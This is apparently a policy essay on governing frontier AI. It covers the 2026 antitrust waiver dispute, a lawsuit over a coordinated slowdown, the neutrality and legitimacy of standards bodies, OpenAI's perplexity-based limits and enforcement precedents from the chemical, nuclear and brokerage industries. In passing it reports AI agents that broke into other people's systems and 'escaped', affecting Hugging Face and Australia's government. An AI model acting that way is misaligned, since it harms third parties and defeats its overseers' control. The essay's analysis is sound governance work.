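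The government's presence at the meeting on 3 December gives the signatories less protection than they might expect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged the scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The accord's four dates still carry little risk, because none of them keeps a product from customers.

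An agreed pause in training is the riskiest of the four acts. Plaintiffs would call it a cut in output and ask the court to condemn it per se. The developers could reply that a training run is research, that they would go on selling their existing models, and that a court shouldn't apply the per se rule to an arrangement it has never seen before. They might well avoid the per se rule and still lose under the rule of reason, where they would have to overcome *Professional Engineers*.

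Developers could reduce the risk by tying a pause to a test result. If each company stops only when its own model fails a published test, and restarts when it has fixed the problem, the agreement looks more like a minimum requirement. But some developers want more time for safety research even when no model has failed a test, and this agreement would not provide it.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

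In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a plan whose second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on both common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

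FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing, a combination he called "moat digging". Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, made a similar complaint about rules written under an antitrust waiver.

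Ferguson's suspicion is consistent with what he said a month earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence. An agreement to slow down would make those releases less frequent. His objection is weaker against an exemption limited to sharing threat information, since a small developer could join the exchange and benefit from it.

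OpenAI took a different position from Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety and had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this coordination to airlines helping each other on safety.

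Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because "safety" covers different kinds of agreement. Companies probably need no waiver to warn each other about a way to break into their models, but they probably do need one to agree to train more slowly. The airline comparison supports only the sharing of warnings, since airlines can pool accident data without agreeing to fly less.

The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson, but it offered nothing binding. Its antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that officials were considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He also said that any frontier lab with a concern could meet with them, but none had asked to, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October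 the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This request went well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a nine-page memo on how companies should handle their own use of the technology and comply with existing law. That is a different subject from what competitors may agree on.

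An agency can use new antitrust guidance to tell companies what the government intends to prosecute, and courts may find the guidance persuasive. But an agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed, as Mondaq points out, so customers and competitors could still sue.

Four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other subscribers. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

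The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Sam Altman's later remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence that they went ahead anyway (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

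The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion and doesn't commit him to delaying anything. The subscribers also have to show that they received a worse product than they would have otherwise, which is hard when companies keep releasing new models. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work helps them more, but only if that work covered pace as well as safety methods.

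Either side could use the pauses that followed as evidence. Courts sometimes infer an agreement when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, so the plaintiffs could argue that it expected the others to slow down too. OpenAI could answer that a company in a working cartel would not have fallen behind, and that it paused because its agents had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's account seems more likely on the public evidence.

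If companies do need legal protection for a pause, they have a few ways to get it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence even against private lawsuits. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The federal government used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It has not tried to apply it to AI training, and Ferguson's views suggest the consultation would be difficult.

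Congress could also pass an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. By mid-September their bill had become part of the annual defence bill, according to NDTV Profit. The exemption would remove some doubt about exchanges that are probably legal already, but it would not cover an agreement to pause.

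A law that ordered every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. They could also lobby for the law together, since the protection for petitioning that did not apply in *Allied Tube* does cover direct requests to Congress. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

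## Neutral and competing issuers, and their legitimacy

Competition law limits how rivals may write a standard together but does not settle who should publish it. A neutral issuer sells nothing the standard covers and is independent of the companies it applies to. A competing issuer is a developer that publishes rules or dates for a market it sells in. Most bodies that AI developers have founded or planned fall between the two, and people who call one of them "neutral" can mean several things.

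### Six kinds of neutrality

| Property | What to check |
|---|---|
| Funding | Whether one company or group could cripple the body by withdrawing its money |
| Board control | Who can dismiss the chief executive and set the budget |
| Votes | Whether the governed companies can pass or block a rule on their own |
| Staff | Where the staff worked before, and where they hope to work next |
| Agenda | Who decides which questions the body takes up |
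| Evidence | Whether the body can inspect models and records itself, or sees only what companies send |

A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the CA/Browser Forum, certificate authorities and browser makers each need the other side's votes to pass a rule, so neither can dictate to the other by voting. But website owners, who have to replace the certificates, have no vote. The PCI Security Standards Council has its own staff, but the card brands control the council.

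Control of a standards body's agenda is easy to miss because it leaves no decision to object to. A body with an independent board could write excellent tests for biological weapons and never consider whether developers should monitor their agents during internal testing. If developers choose which projects to fund, they can keep monitoring off the agenda without ever arguing against it.

Access to evidence is probably the hardest property for an issuer of AI safety standards to secure. A university committee with its own endowment would pass most of the checks in the table, but it could not examine an unreleased model unless the developer let it. A committee of the developers' own engineers would have that access but fail most of the other checks.

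A body can also treat its members equally while favoring them over newcomers and the public. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had one vote each, none of them could easily write a rule around its own product. But equal votes would not stop them from adopting a rule that benefited all three, such as one that was cheap to meet or one that cost a small newcomer as much as it cost them.

### Participation, procedure and results

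Even a neutral body may lack the legitimacy to make rules. A body is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. A retired judge with no shares in any AI company could publish a safety standard, but developers could fairly question her authority to set one.

Writing about the European Union in the 1990s, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's part in making a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure between the two is open, competent and accountable. She argued that participation and results can partly make up for each other. For example, people may accept a central bank they can't vote out if it keeps prices stable. She also argued that a fair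 procedure can't make up for rules that fail, although a corrupt one can discredit both participation and results.

AI developers mostly justify their standards by results, since they know the models best and can presumably write rules that work. But the results of a rule meant to prevent rare disasters are hard to check. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the rule may have been good or the world may have been lucky. This is a reason to put more weight on participation and procedure in AI than in plug design, where the faults in a bad standard soon become obvious.

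Standards organisations have turned these ideas into requirements that an outsider can check. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, requires them to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part, and not to keep people out with high fees. They must also announce new projects, respond to objections and hear appeals. No single interest may dominate. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test of balance is that no category of interest holds more than a third of the seats on the voting committee.

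If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had two seats on a committee of twelve, they would hold half the seats. ANSI's test would allow AI developers four seats in total. But under that test, an auditor that earns most of its income from those three companies would belong to a separate category, so a committee could pass and still depend heavily on the developers.

A committee of the World Trade Organization adopted a similar list for international standards in 2000. Its six principles are transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence with other bodies' work, and attention to developing countries. The principles matter because WTO members have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they can. A country that copied a standard written by three American companies could not easily defend its regulation as based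 on an international standard.

### Choosing a body that others will believe

A company that wants approval for its own method can often choose which body to ask. In 2006 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, a company sponsors a technology whose quality users can't judge. It goes to a certifying body, which learns the technology's quality and decides whether to endorse it. Each body cares about users but also gives some weight to the sponsor's profit, and users know roughly how much. The sponsor therefore looks for the most lenient body whose endorsement users will still believe.

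Suppose two developers each want others to adopt their method of monitoring AI agents. Users think the first developer's method is worth between −12 and 8 to them, with every value equally likely. The second developer has a worse reputation, so users put its method between −16 and 4. Users adopt a method only if they expect to gain from it. Without an endorsement, they expect −2 from the first method and −6 from the second, so they reject both.

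A lenient body endorses any method worth more than −6 to users, and a strict body endorses any worth more than −2. If the lenient body endorses the first developer's method, users know that its value lies between −6 and 8. The average is 1, so they adopt it.

| Developer | Body | Chance of endorsement | Expected value after endorsement | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | Lenient | 70% | 1 | Yes |
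| Better reputation | Strict | 50% | 3 | Yes |
| Worse reputation | Lenient | 50% | −1 | No |
| Worse reputation | Strict | 30% | 1 | Yes |

The developer with the better reputation chooses the lenient body, because its chance of endorsement is 70% there and 50% at the strict body. The other developer has to go to the strict body, where its chance is 30%, because an endorsement from the lenient one would convince nobody. A company's choice of a strict body therefore doesn't prove that its product is better than its rivals'. A sponsor with a weak case can also win users over with a concession, such as licensing its patents for free.

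Lerner and Tirole tested the model with Benjamin Chiao in 2007, using the rules of several dozen standards organisations. As the model predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and better standards tended to come from friendlier bodies. The relationship between friendliness and concessions was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from. The results are correlations, and the quality of a standard is hard to measure, but they suggest that sponsors consider a body's credibility.

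After the incidents of summer 2026, AI developers look more like the sponsor with the worse reputation, so the model predicts that they will want a fairly strict body. But this prediction depends on users being sceptical and able to refuse the product. If customers are content with a lenient endorsement, a developer has little commercial reason to seek a strict one, even if everyone else is worried. A government or an insurer could fill the role of sceptical users by refusing to accept endorsements from a lenient body.

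### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A developer can also propose a measure itself, without a certifying body. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. The third column of the table gives the typical value of *p* (its geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

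| OpenAI model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and to a concrete milestone they must reach before going past it. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI added that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

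The proposal lacks most of what a standard needs. Pachocki set no first limit or date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). He also did not say exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters' account as relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not fill these gaps, and they did not explain what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

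Pachocki listed four problems with the measure himself:

- Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining, including most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near that floor a small improvement may mean a large gain in ability.

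The first problem arises partly because models divide up text differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 800. Another splits the same file into 850 longer tokens and also totals 800. The two predict the file equally well, but the second model's score is 0.94, which looks worse than GPT-4's. Developers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Differences in training data are harder to correct, because a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well without necessarily being more capable at anything else.

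The third problem is more serious for a safety limit. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period the company improved its models mainly through later training and the shift to reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of this improvement. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power for reinforcement learning instead. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, but he does not name them, and the limit might end up depending mostly on them.

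OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify the scores, according to Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. Publishing the code would not solve this, since other developers could then train on it and improve their scores without improving much else. A neutral tester could instead run every developer's base model on a secret collection of newly written text. Developers may well resist this, since they would have to give the tester access to models they have never released in base form.

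OpenAI also knows where its next models are likely to fall on the scale, while other developers' scores are not public, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. A company in that position could propose a limit that its rivals would reach first. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so, and it gave up some secrecy by publishing figures that show competitors where it stands. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

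Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Both companies compete with OpenAI and have an interest in not letting it choose the measure, but Pachocki had already conceded much of their criticism.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described a stronger arrangement. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits, and it called for strong public oversight. The 2026 proposal keeps the idea of a limit and leaves the role of governments open. It is a useful contribution to measurement, but a competing issuer should not also own the test data and decide whether its rivals have passed.

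### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more complete design. It was a US standards body under federal oversight, with a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. Industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire excellent staff and pay for large-scale testing. By the table of properties, the body would be weak on funding but stronger on board control and evidence.

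The body would decide which models counted as "frontier-class" by testing them against benchmarks, whatever country they came from and whether or not their developers released them openly. Startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling in the United States. The body would update the tests every quarter at first and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train for them. Hassabis suggested that it might also help coordinate a slowdown.

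ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign developers would submit to an American body. Hassabis gave only one reason, access to the American market, and it would apply only once the tests were compulsory. The month before, China had called for a global organisation open to every country.

By late September the plan no longer included federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch a body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A draft executive order for a body with government involvement had not won enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, adds that Mark Zuckerberg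 and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

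The last task may give the Authority the most influence. The White House accord calls for external auditors, and if the Authority decides who is qualified, three audited companies will have a large say in who may audit them and their competitors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does so, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. ETV Bharat reports similar doubts about its technical expertise. Adding to CAISI's tests would do no harm, but replacing them would, because the work would move from a public agency to a body set up by the companies it tests. The companies could instead press Congress to give CAISI more money, and OpenAI has called for strengthening it.

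The candidates for the top jobs come from across American politics. According to 李, the group discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

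Several of these people are well qualified, but their past and present jobs could affect their neutrality. Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z before he joined the White House in January 2025, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Christiano would have to step aside from decisions that affected OpenAI, or leave one of his posts. A respected chief executive could embarrass the companies by resigning, which gives them some reason to listen. But if the three companies kept control of the budget and the board, they could wait for the criticism to fade and appoint someone more compliant.

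The reported plan is also narrower than Hassabis's. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations, though they might have to follow the standards once their models passed a capability threshold set by the Authority. The Authority's membership rules were still undecided, and none of the September reports mentions seats for open-source representatives.

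The Authority had probably not launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported in October that it had, but later reports still expected a launch by early 2027. On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which seems unlikely if three of them had just launched their own organization for that purpose.

### Appia and SC 42

OpenAI also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is supposed to turn existing standards into criteria that assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes these as open specifications that would let different organisations and countries reuse each other's evidence. Appia is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that provides a legal home and staff for many open-source projects and gets much of its money from corporate members.

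With a host of this kind, no single developer owns the specifications, so none can take them away or charge rivals for using them. This doesn't settle who controls the text. Large funders often get seats on the governing boards of Linux Foundation projects, while a separate technical committee does the drafting. OpenAI did not describe Appia's board, votes or budget in its announcement, so it is too early to say whether the foundation is neutral.

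Appia could have a lot of influence without writing any requirements. Suppose an international standard requires developers to monitor their agents "appropriately", and under Appia's criteria, a monthly check of 5% of cases is enough. Assessors will pass companies that do the monthly check, and a company that wanted to do only the minimum would have no reason to read the original standard.

Many of the international standards that Appia could draw on come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Each participating country has one vote. A draft international standard normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. No AI developer has a vote of its own, and the procedure for comments and objections is well established. SC 42 does much better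 on procedure and formal voting than the Standards Authority is likely to.

Companies still influence SC 42 through the national committees that decide how each country votes. OpenAI, for example, takes part in SC 42's work. A trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, provides the secretariat for the organisation to which the American committee belongs.

Companies can also distort national votes. In 2007, when Microsoft wanted ISO to approve its Office file format, a large group of companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing help in return for taking part. The Swedish institute annulled its yes vote, officially because one participant had voted twice. ISO's one-country-one-vote rule did not protect against this influx.

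SC 42 has two other weaknesses for frontier safety. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The committee also has no power to examine a developer's models. That limitation matters less for a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could have excellent management records and still release a model that helps people attack power stations.

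Including Appia, OpenAI lists nine standards bodies and consortia that it participates in. A developer with that many options can take a proposal to the one it expects to be most receptive. Belonging to many bodies is normal for a large technology company and doesn't prove anything about its motives, but smaller companies and consumer groups rarely have the resources to follow a proposal through nine sets of meetings.

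### Capture, exclusion and the case for developers

The usual objection to developer-run bodies is capture, meaning the rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Supporters reply that developers have the expertise. Few outsiders have trained a frontier model, and a rule written without anyone who has might demand something useless or impossible.

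That is a good argument for giving developers seats, but not for giving them a majority. The steel companies in *Allied Tube* knew a great deal about electrical conduit, but they were not fair judges of plastic conduit. A committee that met ANSI's one-third test would still have plenty of room for developers' engineers. The other members would need funded technical support to judge whether a difficulty the developers raised was real or just convenient for them.

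Developers of open models object more specifically that a committee of closed-model companies could write rules that open developers can't follow. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw a dangerous version. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users would therefore be impossible for open developers to follow, though it would be routine for OpenAI. The committee could write such a rule through carelessness or because it would be good for business. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to entry for this reason.

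The founders could argue that a small group can start sooner and bring in other developers when their models become capable enough. But companies that join later would have to accept definitions they had no part in writing. Open-model developers should be included from the start, whatever their motives, because they may need testing before release more than their closed rivals do, since they can't recall a model once it is released. Meta is a harder case because it has declined to coordinate, which weakens its grounds for objecting to decisions made without it.

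The public has almost no role in these arrangements. Hugging Face and the Australian government dealt with the results of OpenAI's escaped agents, but none of the reported plans for the Authority gives a seat to people in their position. Other countries have a similar complaint. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, which a body of three American companies does not provide.

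Supporters can rightly reply that wider participation takes time, and three years is too long to wait for a rule about systems that change every few months. But companies working by themselves might not be quick either. In Simcoe's data on internet standards, work slowed as commercial participation rose. The need for speed is a better reason to publish a provisional rule early and let outsiders comment afterwards than to never consult them.

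Secrecy, the last argument for developer-run bodies, seems instead to favor independent testing. Testers need access to unreleased models, and developers may trust a body of their own more than a public committee with dozens of members. But competitors would help run that body, so they could learn about each other's release plans, as they could under Musk's proposal that labs test each other's models. Independent testing avoids this problem. OpenAI already lets CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test its systems, and credits their work with concrete improvements.

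## Enforcement with and without a regulator

Independent testers can find that a developer has broken a safety rule, but someone still has to make the developer fix it. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

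### Ways to make a broken rule costly

Suppose a developer has promised to keep a working shutdown mechanism on every model it tests, and an auditor finds that a third of its models have none. The body that issued the rule could expel the developer, but that hurts the developer only if membership is worth having. The body would also lose the developer's dues, and the developer would no longer have to follow the rule.

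The auditor or the issuer could publish the finding. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual report on safety tests. Critics said this broke its public commitments, and Google published a short report about three weeks later. The criticism probably helped bring about the report, but customers had been using the model the whole time.

Customers could leave, or an insurer could refuse to cover the developer until it fixes the mechanism. These penalties can be strong, but they depend on customers and insurers caring about the rule. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies, which suggests some insurers would rather avoid the risk than inspect it.

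A contract could also make the promise enforceable in court. The members of a body could agree in advance on a sum each would pay for a breach, much as shops end up paying for breaches of the card brands' rules. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish a company rather than compensate for a loss, and it is hard to say what OpenAI loses when Google skips a test.

A developer that breaks a public promise may be liable even without a contract. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue if a false statement misled them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order about its privacy practices. But the promise has to be specific enough to be false. A company that promised "robust" controls is much safer in court than one that promised a shutdown mechanism on every model, so this kind of liability encourages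 vague promises.

Finally, a public authority could fine the developer, order it to stop, or take away its permission to sell. Unlike expulsion, a public penalty still works on a company that refuses to cooperate.

| Means | Competing issuer | Member-run body | Neutral issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Has no members to expel | Yes, at a cost to its own budget | Yes, or it can withdraw a certificate |
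| Publicity | Yes, but people will doubt its complaints about rivals | Yes, if the members allow it | Yes, and people are more likely to believe it |
| Lost customers or insurance | Only if it supplies or buys from the other company | If buyers or insurers require membership | If buyers or insurers require its certificate |
| Contract | With its own customers and suppliers | With its members | With the companies it certifies |
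| Liability for a broken promise | Mostly for its own promises | If it makes members publish definite promises | If it makes certified companies do so |
| Public penalties | No | Only under a law that grants the power | Only if it is a public authority or a law grants the power |

A company that issues a safety standard can do little to enforce it against rivals unless it has the unusual power to control access to the market, as a browser maker does. A neutral issuer is more credible than a member-run body, but it has no more legal power unless a law or contract grants it.

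### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. In the 1990s each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but apparently never did.

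Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions data that American plants must report to the government, covering roughly 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and industry, and compared the prediction with the actual figure. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same industry. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up their improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

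Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have improved slowly for some other reason, such as having older plants. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from such differences, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They relied on characteristics of each plant's parent company that should affect whether the company joined but not how much the plant polluted.

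They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of lost progress. The estimate depends on the assumption about parent companies, which nobody can fully test. A large, well-known parent may be more likely to join and also run its plants differently. Both studies also rely on plants' own reports and end before the association began to require independent certification in the 2000s.

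In a companion paper, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly 69%. Their method was similar, so a reader who accepts the pollution estimate should take the accident estimate seriously too.

The difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so a company that learns a better way to prevent explosions has a strong reason to use it. But most of the damage from pollution falls on other people. If this explanation is right, unenforced AI rules may work for agents that delete a customer's files, but much less well for agents that break into strangers' networks.

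### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. About every two years, a team of the institute's staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches the operators work, interviews staff and looks for weaknesses. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

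The institute does not publish the ratings. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute's president instead showed them, company by company, to a gathering of chief executives once a year. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among colleagues who knew it and knew that an accident at his plant could ruin them.

The ratings affect operators' insurance costs as well as their pride. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership of the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums. An operator that left the institute would have trouble insuring its plant.

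The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up the institute's peer pressure, which was sometimes not enough on its own. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years to improve how it ran the plant, without much success. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the company's board blaming its senior management, which helped force out the chairman and president soon afterwards.

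The industry's record improved a good deal in the 1980s and 1990s, with far fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. Nobody can tell how much the institute contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

### Reasons to police a rival

Each nuclear company had good reasons to worry about safety at the others' plants. The public and the government tended to treat a serious accident anywhere as a reason to distrust every plant. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every American reactor can also be charged up to about $158 million per reactor. And in the 1980s most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company could teach another to run its reactor more safely without losing customers.

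Sharing the cost of disasters would give AI developers a reason to inspect one another. Suppose that whenever one of six developers caused a disaster, each of the six had to pay $500 million. If inspecting one developer cut its yearly chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 1%, each of the other five would save an average of $5 million a year. They would be willing to pay for a thorough inspection and would complain if the developer ignored the findings. AI developers do not currently share costs this way. If one of them has an accident, its victims may sue it, and its customers may move to a rival.

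AI developers share some of the political risk. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would also cover OpenAI's larger rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for regulation, so new rules may worry them less than they worry Meta. Other government action has applied to one company at a time. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs.

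Developers therefore have a weaker reason to police each other than nuclear operators had. They also have a stronger reason to keep their rivals' inspectors out, because an engineer on loan from a competitor would see unreleased models. An AI body could copy the institute's visits and private ratings fairly easily. But without shared costs, or a regulator or insurer that uses the ratings, a bad rating would mostly just embarrass the developer.

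### FINRA's powers over stockbrokers

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, many of which compete with each other. Its members fund it, but its staff can still demand documents and testimony from a firm or a broker, and someone who refuses to answer can lose the right to work for any member. In 2021 FINRA ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, partly for system failures and misleading information that hurt its customers.

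A firm or broker who disputes a penalty can go to a hearing panel, then to FINRA's appeals council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The SEC also oversees FINRA's rulemaking. FINRA, an industry body, normally drafts a rule and proposes when it should take effect. The SEC, a public agency, publishes the proposal for comment and then approves or rejects it.

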